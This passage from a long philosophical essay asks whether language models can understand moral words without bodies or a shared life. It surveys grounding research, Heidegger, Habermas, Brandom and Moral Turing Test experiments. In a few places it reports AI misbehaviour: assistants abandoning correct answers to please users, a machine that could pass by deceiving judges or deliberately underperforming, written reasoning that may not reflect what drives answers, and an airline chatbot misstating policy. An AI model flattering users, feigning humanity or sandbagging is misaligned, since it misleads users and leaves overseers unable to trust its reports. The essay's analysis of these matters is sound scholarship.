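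He acknowledges that his argument has limits. It rests on what we can coherently imagine, and a being might seem possible only because we don't yet know what thinking requires. He does not claim that language models think, and he accepts that a being without senses could not think everything that we do. But if he is right about *two*, an agent can learn some kinds of meaning without a body. Stahl would then have to show that moral meanings in particular require one. "Hurt" seems at least partly like "red", but "promise" and "fair" seem closer to "two", because what matters about a promise is what it commits someone to, not how it looks or sounds.

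### What people learn without sight

People blind from birth can show how much of a word's meaning is available without the sense it seems to depend on. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked about two dozen such people, and a similar number of sighted people, to rate how close pairs of verbs were in meaning. Some verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others described light. For the visual verbs, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. Like sighted people, blind people distinguished a long stare from a brief glance, and a fierce blaze from a faint glow.

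In another study from 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people who were blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by their appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. They seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, which is a good guide to whether it has fur or feathers but a poor guide to its colour.

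These results are evidence that people can learn what words about seeing mean without being able to see. They do not show that people can learn language without a body, because every participant could hear, touch things and move around while talking with other people. Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked all senses from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Even if he is right, the same may not be true of a machine, which need not develop as a child does.

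### What models learn from text

Language models trained only on text provide a more extreme comparison. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models' ratings of words with people's. The version that Qihui Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covered about 4,400 words. Some of the scales measured qualities such as how emotional a word is or how easily it calls up a mental image. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of their senses, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hand, foot or mouth.

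The models' ratings were most like people's on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less like them on the sensory scales, and least like them on the scales for bodily action. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales. The 2023 version adds that the resemblance does not seem to increase in proportion to the amount of sensory training, and that partial access to the senses might be enough for humanlike concepts.

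This is good evidence that text leaves out some of what people know through their bodies, and that images restore part of it. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because someone who rates how strongly she experiences pasta with her mouth is reporting on her own life, whereas a model has to guess what people would report. A bad guess does not show that the model misunderstands the word "pasta". The models also did well on emotion, where one might have expected a machine without feelings to do worst, and this is important for moral words.

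*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a larger difference with another method. Psychologists often study a concept by asking people to list its properties. For abstract nouns, people mention sensations, emotions and social situations as well as definitions. The researchers repeated two such experiments with 21 language models and found a large, consistent gap between how the models and people grounded abstract concepts. They then examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's activity into features researchers can try to interpret. They did find features related to sensation and movement, inner states and social life.

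So a model can contain information about such experiences even if its lists differ from people's. A person asked about "justice" may think first of a time when someone cheated her, while a model may produce something closer to an encyclopedia entry because its training rewarded such answers. The experiments show the answers that people and models give, which may not include all the information they have.

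### Cameras and robots

Many systems no longer depend only on text. A network trained on captioned photographs learns which visual features go with the word "horse", which looks much like the second step of Harnad's own proposal. But according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argues that such training merely replaces the Chinese dictionary with a dictionary of Chinese and images, in which the images are also statistical codes. Searle gave a similar answer to the robot reply. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes his answer as the claim that a camera supplies "just more Chinese".

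The eye also turns light into nerve signals before the brain can use it, so the fact that a computer receives images as code cannot be the whole problem. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) gives a better reason to want more than pictures. It distinguishes between a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a person's (T2) and one that can also do everything a person can do with the things it talks about (T3). Captioned photographs teach a network to name horses, but not to lead one across a road. Harnad says that ChatGPT lacks this kind of grounding.

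Some robots now have a small part of it. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, learned from text and images on the web and from recordings of robots carrying out tasks. When someone told it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on a table. The robot recordings did not have to teach it what "extinct" means, because it could draw on what it had learned from the web. A machine of this sort can find the coconut, which the octopus could not have done. RT-2 is far from T3 because it could perform only a modest range of movements, but it shows that words learned largely from text can guide what a machine does with physical objects.

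Tests of moral perception have been less encouraging. Zhu and Lazar count EgoNormia, a test from 2025, among the results that cast doubt on moral reasoning in models. It uses first-person videos of people dealing with one another, with 1,853 questions about what the person wearing the camera should do next, and why. The questions cover matters such as safety, privacy and how close to stand to somebody. People scored 92 per cent, while the best models got only about half right.

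A model that can explain in writing why one should give an injured person space may therefore fail to notice that the person in the video is injured. This supports Stahl's suspicion that success with descriptions does not carry over to situations. But the human participants did not touch or talk to anyone in the videos either. They received the same kind of input as the models and did far better. Their lifelong experience of being among people may explain this, but the test can't separate that from other differences, such as how well a model follows events over time. The results also concern models from early 2025, so they don't show what current ones can do.

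### The word "hurt"

A model can learn a great deal about "hurt" from text. It can learn that burns usually hurt more than scratches, that an insult can hurt without injuring anyone, that a surgeon who cuts an anaesthetised patient injures him without hurting him at the time, and that people sometimes hide pain out of pride or fear. It can also learn that hurting somebody needs a justification, that there is usually one for a vaccination, and that amusement doesn't justify hurting anyone. This is enough for many moral questions, and the model can learn it in the way conceptual role theory suggests, from how "hurt" relates to words such as "injure", "comfort" and "apologise".

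Cameras and touch sensors would help the model apply the word "hurt" to what is happening now. Suppose the model controls a robot that helps a patient out of bed. It may know from text that a tight grip hurts, but it needs a pressure sensor to know that its own grip is tight, and a camera to see the patient wince while he says that he is fine. Without these sensors, it could seriously harm him. That harm would come from a lack of evidence, though, and a nurse could supply some of that evidence by telling the robot to let go. The sensors would also give the model's word "hurt" the kind of connection to bodies and behaviour that Harnad asks for.

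Even with perfect sensors, the robot might not know what pain feels like. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts bodily experience as part of what a word means to us, citing the relief of sitting down even for "chair". Soeffner adds that a baby's babbling has a sensual and emotional side before it has any content, so human beings attach words to something they already feel. Harnad thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that we have no explanation of why a robot that passed T3 would need to have that feeling.

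A word can have associations for us that are not part of its meaning. A person who has always used a wheelchair may never have felt relief at sinking into a chair after a long walk, but she still knows what "chair" means. Pain is a harder case because the feeling is what makes it pain, whereas relief is just something that often accompanies chairs. Someone who has never felt pain is plausibly missing part of what the rest of us mean by "hurt", even if she never misuses the word.

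She may still be able to make moral judgements about it. Men work as midwives, and judges award damages for burns worse than any they have had. But these people have felt other pains and can extrapolate from them. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a very rare condition, provide a stricter test because they feel little or no pain from injuries throughout their lives.

In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 people with this condition to a group without it. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much pain situations described in words would cause. The patients were also about as likely as the comparison group to see pain in someone's face. But when they watched videos of accidents that did not show the victim's reaction, their estimates of the pain were lower on average and varied more. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher estimates, while the comparison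 group showed no such link.

So people who have never felt a pain can still learn from others how bad it is and recognise it in other people's faces. Personal experience seems to help most when nobody has described the pain or shown it. This matters morally because someone who underestimates how much a fall hurts may too easily excuse the person who caused it. But we would not deny that these patients are moral agents or that they know it is wrong to hurt people.

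The comparison with machines is imperfect, because the patients had presumably known fear, grief and disappointment, and could use these to imagine pain. Human evidence can't show how well a being that has never felt anything bad would judge suffering. Researchers can at least check a machine's estimates against what people in pain report, including in cases where the victim shows no reaction. A machine might get all these estimates right and still be indifferent to the pain, and Stahl's appeal to being in the world is partly about that indifference.

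## Being in the world and sharing a life with others

Stahl writes that to understand meaning, an agent has to be in the world "in a Heideggerian sense" and share a life-world with others, whom it can meet on an equal level. This requires more than the ability to move among things. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body and sensors and can steer around table legs and sleeping dogs, but it treats a child's drawing on the floor no differently from an old newspaper.

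### The hammer

Heidegger thought that in everyday life we are mostly busy using things and hardly look at them. He therefore rejected, as an account of everyday life, philosophers' frequent picture of the mind as an observer that perceives objects and then works out what they are good for. In a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger*, he says that the less we stare at a hammer and the more we use it, the better we know it as the thing it is. Someone could measure its weight, shape and hardness precisely without finding out what a hammer is.

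In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger follows the hammer's purpose through several steps:

1. The hammer is for hammering.
2. Hammering is for fastening something.
3. Fastening it gives protection against bad weather.
4. The protection is for the sake of giving somebody shelter.

The series stops with a person, because a person is not a tool for some further job. People's own existence is an issue for them, roughly meaning that they care how their lives go and who they become. The earlier steps depend on this last one. If nobody minded getting wet, mending the roof would have no point, and the hammer would have no role in it.

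The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* explains that, for Heidegger, things are near or far depending on whether they matter to us. A father whose daughter is ill at home is nearer to her than to the colleague at the next desk. Moods show us how things matter before we calculate anything. Someone who is afraid of a dog sees a threat without first recording the length of its teeth and assigning them a negative value.

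Being-in-the-world is this whole involvement, so having a body and sensors is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Heidegger for never explaining what our physical bodies contribute. He also left open the possibility that non-human beings exist in the way we do, and Stahl likewise sees no reason in principle why a computer could never do so.

A language model can reason well about what a hammer is for. If someone writes that a storm is coming and a roof tile is loose, it will probably suggest a repair and warn against climbing a ladder in high wind. It can work out that the repair is meant to keep the user sheltered, although it has no need for shelter itself.

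Not caring about anything may not stop a computer from understanding. Heidegger describes a kind of anxiety in which everything loses its significance, which the philosopher William Blattner thinks is what we now call depression. A severely depressed carpenter may not care whether his own roof leaks, but he still knows what a hammer is for, and that it would be wrong to hit someone with it. Heidegger could answer that the carpenter still cares about his own existence, and that he cared about much more when he learned his trade. It is therefore more plausible to claim that nobody could *come* to understand hammers, or right and wrong, without ever having cared about anything.

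### Skill and care

Hubert Dreyfus drew on Heidegger for his account of skilled coping. A person who copes skilfully with her surroundings does not consult rules, and she may not notice the things she is using. In one of his examples, Dreyfus uses a door correctly on his way out of a room but experiences only the possibility of going out.

He and his brother Stuart described how people acquire such skills. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds her instructor names. Later she also goes by the sound of the engine, and after some years she slows down for a ball rolling into the road without thinking of any rule. The brothers held that learners stop depending on rules only if they care about their successes and failures. A driver who feels sick after nearly hitting a cyclist at a junction starts to see that kind of junction differently, while one who didn't care might only add another rule.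 They thought that most moral conduct was a skill of the same sort, as when a considerate man gives up his seat on the bus without consulting a principle.

Some researchers tried to build machines on Heidegger's ideas. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argued that the remedy was to make such machines more Heideggerian. He complained that Brooks's robots reacted to fixed features of their surroundings, and that the significance of those features never changed as the robots gained experience. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, he thought a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. That may be true of human-like intelligence, but Stahl's premise is a much stronger claim because it has to cover any understanding of moral meaning, however unlike ours.

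The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, a reader often has to see why someone is ashamed or proud. Haugeland argued that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt or self-respect, and that only such a being can really read.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasted his approach to the old language programs with Searle's. Haugeland had observed that the programs failed and tried to explain why, whereas Searle argued that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. Haugeland's explanation was that computers could not follow stories because they did not care, so a computer that follows stories without caring is evidence against it. This matters now because current language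 models can usually say why a man might blush when people praise him for his brother's work. Haugeland's defenders could reply that this is not really reading, but that is Searle's kind of claim.

They could also ask whether training gives a model something to care about. Developers often train models with rewards, which are numbers that an algorithm uses to adjust the network. This makes the model better at reaching a goal, but reaching a goal is not the same as caring about it. The vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but nobody thinks it dreads running out. If it does run out, it stops until somebody charges it, then works as before. An animal that runs out of food dies, so it has something to lose, although this doesn't prove that only living things can care.

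### Words in a form of life

Involvement with things is also involvement with other people. Heidegger gives the example of a person walking past a field. The walker keeps to the edge because the field belongs to someone, even if the owner is nowhere in sight. He knows to do this because he has learned to see the field as other people in his society do, not because of the physical features of the soil.

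Wittgenstein made a similar point about words. He imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" to an assistant, who brings him one. The call's meaning depends on the work they are doing together. Wittgenstein used "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions in which words have their use. The word "sorry", for example, has a use because people resent injuries, regret having caused them and sometimes forgive them. If creatures that never resented anything made the same sound, it could hardly be an apology.

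For a large class of cases, though not all, Wittgenstein equated a word's meaning with its use. Stahl requires a computer to take part in using and developing a language, which is more than using words correctly. A tourist who reads "sorry" aloud from a phrasebook at the right moment uses the word correctly but may not know whether she has apologised or asked someone to move.

Habermas's account of the life-world shows how much people take for granted in such uses. On a building site, an older worker tells a young newcomer to fetch some beer and be quick about it. He assumes, without saying so, that the morning break is about to start, that the men drink beer during it, that the newest man fetches it, and that there is a shop nearby. If the newcomer asks "Why me?", or the shop turns out to be shut, one of these assumptions comes up for discussion, but the others stay in the background, and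 nobody could put that whole background into words at once.

A language model can usually list many of these assumptions when asked, so it has picked up much of the background from text. But a longer list would not put it in the newcomer's position, because he has to decide whether to go, and the other men will treat him differently if he refuses.

### What a promise commits a speaker to

According to Habermas, anyone who says something seriously to another person claims that what she says, or at least what it presupposes, is true, that it is right for her to say it in this situation, and that she means it. The hearer may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must be ready to defend them. For example, Ruth makes all three claims if she seriously tells her housebound neighbour, "I promise to bring your medicine at six."

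| Claim | What Ruth claims | How the neighbour might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | She can collect the medicine by six. | "The chemist closes at five." |
| Rightness | It is appropriate for her to do this. | "I don't want anyone but my daughter to see my prescriptions." |
| Sincerity | She intends to come. | "You said that last week." |

If the neighbour accepts the promise, he is entitled to rely on it and doesn't need to ask anyone else. He can also release Ruth from it, which she cannot do for herself. If she doesn't come, she owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology, and he may trust her less next time.

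Ruth also needs to recognise when an obligation no longer holds. Badea and Artus retell a case from Plato in which you have borrowed a friend's knife, and he demands it back so that he can kill a man who has upset him. Returning the knife because people should return what they borrow would miss the point of the practice.

Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, argued that even a person who rejects such obligations relies on some of them. If he argues seriously that he owes nobody any reasons, he is already giving somebody reasons, which conflicts with his claim. In Stahl's view, Apel and Habermas showed that taking part in communication is always "a morally charged activity".

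Critics of discourse ethics object that a person might accept these norms while arguing and ignore them afterwards, as a thief might debate property honestly and then steal a bicycle. This objection is serious for Apel's attempt to base morality on the norms of argument, but less so for Stahl. He needs only the weaker claim that people who talk to one another already hold one another to some norms, so a speaker who could never be held to any would lack part of what talking involves.

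### How anyone gets into the circle

Stahl's requirement is circular, since joining moral discussion and understanding it each depend on the other. If each had to come first, nobody could begin. Stahl answers that people grow into both through upbringing and learning.

The answer works because both taking part and understanding come in degrees. A two-year-old says "sorry" because her father tells her to, and she may understand only that it ends the scolding. He still treats it as an apology and shows her the mark on her brother's arm. A few years later she understands the word well, and she may refuse to say it because she thinks she has done nothing wrong.

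Upbringing starts even earlier than this. In a passage that a blog reproduces as *from hubert dreyfus being in world* (2016), Dreyfus remarks that what a Japanese baby does and how things show up for it make it Japanese, more than its thoughts, if it has any. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) describes a later stage, when a child learns norms of behaviour, comes to connect effort with reward, and gradually associates these ideas with the word "fair". When she protests "That's unfair!", she draws on all of them, and her use of the word may in turn affect how other people use it.

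So the circle does not rule out machines either. If a child can begin with almost no understanding because the people around her treat her as a participant, a machine's initial lack of understanding does not rule out its beginning too. Stahl accepts this, provided the machine goes through something like an upbringing.

### Is training an upbringing?

In *The Age of Artificial Intelligences*, Capurro (2020) recalls arguing in 1987, following Dreyfus, that AI is based on explicit formal rules, whereas human understanding is embodied and takes place in a world shared with others. The part about rules does not fit language models, which learn from what people have written to one another and then from people's reactions to the models' own answers. This roughly resembles an upbringing, since a child also hears a lot of talk and is often corrected.

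But a child joins in conversation almost from birth. Her parents answer her babbling, and her first words get her things she wants. A model joins in only after processing text written for other people, usually more than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

A child also has lasting relationships. If she breaks a promise to her sister, she still has to face her at dinner, and her sister may refuse to lend her anything for a month. By contrast, a person who gives a model's answer a low rating normally never deals with the model again. Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations. This provides some continuity, but less than sisters have, because a user can delete the notes and start afresh.

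A low rating in training changes how a model behaves later, much as a scolding changes a child. But the training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers directly, and this works whether or not the model recognises that it did something wrong. A very small child may also learn to avoid an angry voice without recognising that she did something wrong. An older child can understand the reproach, and can also reject it. As far as anyone knows, a model has nothing to fear from a bad rating and loses nothing it values.

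Stahl's demand for an equal footing is harder to interpret. One standard is Habermas's ideal of discussion free of coercion, in which everyone may question any claim. Language models do badly by this standard if they just tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that five leading assistants often gave up correct answers when users questioned them. Developers have since worked on the problem, but they still decide what training rewards, and they can retrain or withdraw a model that refuses.

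But equal standing cannot be necessary for understanding moral words. Slaves lacked equal standing with their owners but understood "injustice" at least as well. Stahl could reply that slaves made promises and settled quarrels among themselves as equals. That is true, and it suggests that a learner needs somebody who takes her word seriously.

### Do language models take part in language?

People treat language models as partners in conversation. By the summer of 2025, according to a study by OpenAI and academic economists, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week. Models may also influence how the language develops. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in online talks used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

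These facts count against the simplest reading of Stahl's claim that computers cannot be part of a language's use and development. But something can influence a language without taking part in it. The telegraph, for example, encouraged people to write short sentences because they paid by the word, but it was not a speaker of the language.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) makes a better argument, that speakers can inherit reference from a community. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and that a student called Luke, who has read one mistaken line about Peano, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, yet he can still refer to Peano through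 the community that uses the name.

If this is enough for Luke, a model's lack of experience does not by itself prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. They leave open whether models do belong, but think they look more like Luke than like the ants. They compare models with an imaginary man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use the screen and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect that most people would say he had joined our community.

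Izzy's message reminds us that we also imagine him as lonely and wanting to get out, so a good deal is at stake for him. This affects whether his plea is a real plea, though it hardly affects whether his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that a word's history is usually not enough to settle what it means without the speaker's intentions. Suppose a cricket bat is stuck in a window, and everyone can see what it is except Sita, who thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the cricket bat. The paper concludes that if a model has no intentions, nothing settles which kind of bat its sentence is about.

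In response to this sort of objection, Mandelkern and Linzen say that a speaker may need only an implicit intention to use words as her community does. A young child can have this intention without knowing what a linguistic community is, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models. They say it is an open question whether models meet even this modest standard. The surrounding text also usually shows which kind of bat a model's answer is about, since advice to call a wildlife rescuer would make no sense for cricket equipment. People who raise the objection would say that this helps readers interpret the words but does not show that the model meant anything by them.

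Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does little to support the view that models *grasp* meaning. On their account, reference is easy because it doesn't depend on what the speaker understands. Luke, for example, can refer to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

Pock and colleagues make the bolder claim that models already grasp morality "in concept". In their theory, a concept such as fairness consists of everything that signifies fairness and everything that fairness signifies. Values come from a long social history full of conflict, and much of that history is written down. A model trained on enough of this writing therefore reflects the whole society's concept better than any individual could. They even think a body would be a hindrance, because it would tie the model to one point of view. They acknowledge that mainly oral cultures leave few traces in the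 text and that the society a model reflects is unjust.

This is a good account of how a model could know an enormous amount about what people mean by "fair". But whether the model grasps the concept depends largely on how the theory defines a concept. If grasping a concept means having the right connections between signs, a system that has learned those connections grasps it, and nothing more could be missing. Stahl would not accept this definition. Pock and colleagues themselves say that models lack an *Umwelt*, a world in which some things are important to them, and having such a world is close to what Stahl thinks understanding requires.

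A participant also has to take a position. Someone who repeated every view about fairness ever held would not be defending any of them. Pock and colleagues object to training on human feedback partly because it narrows a model to its trainers' values and may make it "forget" the history behind them. But this training also gives an assistant fairly steady views, which a user can challenge.

Soeffner denies that any of this amounts to having a world. He calls AI "profoundly worldless" and notes that a self-driving car does not change how it drives to suit the music. He grants that machines achieve so much that it would also be misleading to say they simply don't understand, so he describes them as "not not understanding".

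The car is a weak example because an engineer could easily make it drive more gently when the radio plays a lullaby, and Soeffner would still not conclude that it had a world. He thinks machines lack conscious experience, and he allows that a machine with a conscious self embedded in the world would be different. His case against current models therefore depends on the assumption that they have no experience, which he mostly takes for granted.

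The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that to mean something is to take on commitments in a practice where people keep track of one another's commitments. This view does not depend on experience. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but a person who says this also takes on commitments. She may not go on to say that the thing is green or has no colour, and others may ask for her reasons.

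Unlike the parrot, language models can usually say what follows from a statement, what it rules out and what reasons support it. It is less clear that they can be bound by what they say. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. The airline refused the claim because its policy did not allow this, and then argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statement. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay, so the airline, rather than the chatbot, was bound by the statement.

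Air Canada would probably have been liable for a clerk's mistake too. But Moffatt could also have complained to the clerk, who might have felt ashamed, apologised, or taken more care with the next passenger. A current model could write a better apology than many clerks, but if Brandom is right, the text would count as an apology only if the model could owe someone an apology.

This gives a reason to doubt that models make promises or apologies in their own name, but it does not show that they fail to understand them. A court interpreter who translates a witness's "I promise" makes no promise herself, and she may understand the words better than anyone else in the room. Brandom's supporters would answer that she understands them because she makes promises outside her work, and that a model never does. People may learn what promises are that way. But to show that a model cannot understand them,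 these philosophers would have to find something about promises that it gets wrong because it has never made one, or else hold that being able to make a promise is part of what "understanding promises" means.

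## The Moral Turing Test and how machines have done on it

One way to look for such mistakes is to question a machine about promises, blame and fairness, and see whether its answers reveal that it is a machine. Stahl used a test of this kind, the Moral Turing Test, to avoid settling what meaning and morality are. He expected computers to fail it.

### From the imitation game to the moral test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in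 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that he did not claim that success in the game would logically guarantee thought.

In a 2000 paper, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser restricted the Turing test's conversation to morality. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so a test based on one theory would not satisfy supporters of another. This test avoids that problem because the judge only has to tell the machine from the person, which doesn't require an ethical theory.

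Allen and his co-authors had doubts about their proposal. People who can explain themselves do better in a conversation, but many people act well without being able to say why. They therefore considered giving the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with any clues to their identity removed. But then the judge might recognise the machine because it behaves better. Suppose a cashier hands over too much change, and the person sometimes keeps it while the machine always returns it. The judge can tell them apart, but this is no reason to fail the machine.

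Their solution was the comparative Moral Turing Test. The judge says whether the machine or the person acted less morally, and the machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the person. This may be too lenient. If judges think the machine behaved worse in 45 cases out of 100, it passes, even if one of the 45 is a killing. People also behave badly quite often, and we might expect more of a machine because, as DeBaets (2014) argues in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, machines do not face our temptations and programmers can prevent them from ever acting out of greed or revenge.

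Another variant concerns moral standing, or whether what happens to the machine matters morally. *The Turing triage test* (Sparrow, 2004) starts with a dilemma in which only one of two people can be saved. A machine passes if the choice is still a moral dilemma when the machine replaces one of the people. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thought machines were unlikely to pass until they had bodies and faces about as expressive as ours. A machine could fail his test and still be answerable for what it does, so the test does not bear directly on Stahl's question.

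### Why Stahl expected failure

According to Stahl, a computer would need to know the inner states of moral agents, the social process by which people hold one another responsible, and the morality that their society accepts in order to converse competently about morality.

Suppose the judge writes, "My sister sold our mother's piano without telling me. Should I forgive her?" A sensible answer might consider whether the sister was ashamed of needing the money, whether the mother had agreed to the sale, and what siblings usually owe each other over family belongings. These points affect one another. If the sister believed the piano was hers, most people would blame her less. Stahl thought only someone who understood the whole situation could keep track of these connections.

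He also doubted whether every human would pass, because some people argue badly and observers disagree about what is moral. This worry applies to only one of his two descriptions of the test, in which the machine has to convince the judge that it is a moral agent. A person who argues badly might fail to do that. In the other description, which is the version by Allen and his co-authors, the judge only has to say which speaker is the machine.

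Stahl conceded that he saw "little if any difference" between the moral test and Turing's original, and thought that a computer able to pass the original could probably pass the moral one too. This is plausible, since an interrogator in Turing's game could also ask about the piano.

### Results since 2024

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They made ten pairs of answers explaining whether and why an action was wrong, with one answer in each pair from an undergraduate and the other from GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults first rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then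 revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified which one significantly more often than chance.

GPT-4 therefore failed the strict test, in which the judge must be unable to tell the machine from a human. But the researchers suggest that it may have been identifiable because its answers were too good, which is the problem Allen and his co-authors had worried about. The ratings offer only limited support for GPT-4 on the comparative test, because that test compares conduct and these raters compared short essays about other people's conduct.

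GPT-4's win may also be partly due to how its answers were written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the preference to their style. The human answers also came from undergraduates writing for an experiment, which is not a very demanding comparison.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) chose a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics advice column for the *New York Times*. The Decoder reported that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The two did not differ significantly in nuance. The researchers concluded that a machine can pass the comparative Moral Turing Test.

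The result shows that people like the model's advice, which is weaker evidence that the advice is good. The raters recruited by Kilov and colleagues did not prefer philosophers' answers to the public's, so a model may not need much expertise to beat an expert with such raters. The Cosmos Institute essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues more confidently that the best models probably reason better about morality than the median human, and recommends that doubters put their favourite moral problems to one. This is an informal version of the same test, with one judge who knows which answers come from the machine.

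Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested programs on Turing's original game in a 2025 experiment. Students and paid online participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. Some of the programs had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet slang.

| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
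|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, not playing a character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, not playing a character | 21% |

With the character, GPT-4.5 did much better than Turing had predicted. Judges identified it correctly only 27 per cent of the time, less often than they would have by guessing at random. They identified ELIZA, a simple rule-following program from the 1960s, correctly about three times in four. Their mistakes about such a simple program show how easily a judge can go wrong in five minutes.

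None of these experiments is quite the test that Allen and his co-authors first described. Jones and Bergen's judges could talk about anything and mostly made small talk, while the raters in the two moral experiments could not ask questions. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment from 2024 in which people were only modestly better than chance at spotting models' moral judgements. Together with Stahl's concession, this makes it likely that a current model could pass a short Moral Turing Test.

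### The part of Stahl's prediction that failed

Stahl's prediction was right about the computers he knew. The programs of his day never came close to passing, and Jones and Bergen published their results 21 years after his paper.

His explanation has held up less well. He thought a computer could pass only if it understood a language, and that this understanding came from having a body, emotions and a life shared with others. GPT-4.5 had no body, had never lived with anyone and, as far as anyone knows, had no emotions.

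A defender of Stahl could say that GPT-4.5 understands the conversation, but then understanding takes less than he thought. If she says instead that it doesn't, she has to accept that a machine can pass the test without understanding. Stahl may still be right that computers do not grasp meaning, but she could no longer cite their failure in conversation as evidence. She would also give up what set Stahl apart from Searle, who never expected better answers to settle whether computers understand.

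Stahl could reasonably ask for a longer test. In five minutes, a judge may not get past the facts of the piano sale. Over several hours, she could return to an earlier answer, change one detail, or ask how the speaker had handled a quarrel in their own family and check the story for contradictions. A model that passes the five-minute test could still fail the longer one. But if the longer conversation is about morality in general rather than the speaker's own life, it is hard to name a question that a current model would reliably fail for lack of understanding. A judge would be more likely to recognize the model by its smooth answers.

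### The case against imitation

In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that it is a mistake to base a moral test on imitation. The first of their several objections was about deception. If the judge asks, "Are you a computer?", an honest machine says yes and fails. GPT-4.5 did best when it was told to pretend to be someone. Even if the pretence is no worse than bluffing at poker, because the judge has agreed to play a game, it is odd for a machine to fail a test of morality by being honest.

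They also feared that a machine could pass despite poor reasoning, or by performing below its ability. A car that can brake within a tenth of a second might have to wait about as long as a human driver to seem human. The comparative test does not penalize a machine for behaving better than people, but a machine could still pass with poor reasoning, because a judge who reads about an action may not learn why the machine chose it.

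Arnold and Scheutz recommended verification instead, meaning that designers should build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and use to predict reliably how the systems will act. This is easy for the consent program with two rows, since anyone can read its table and see what it will tell the surgeon. It is much harder for a language model. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but inspecting that text helps only if it reflects what determines the answer.

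### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A clerk who approves a kidney transplant because the patient needs it most may reach the same decision as one who approves every tenth file, but only the first can be relied on in later cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham also uses transplants as its example in its account of the paper, which one of its philosophers co-wrote.

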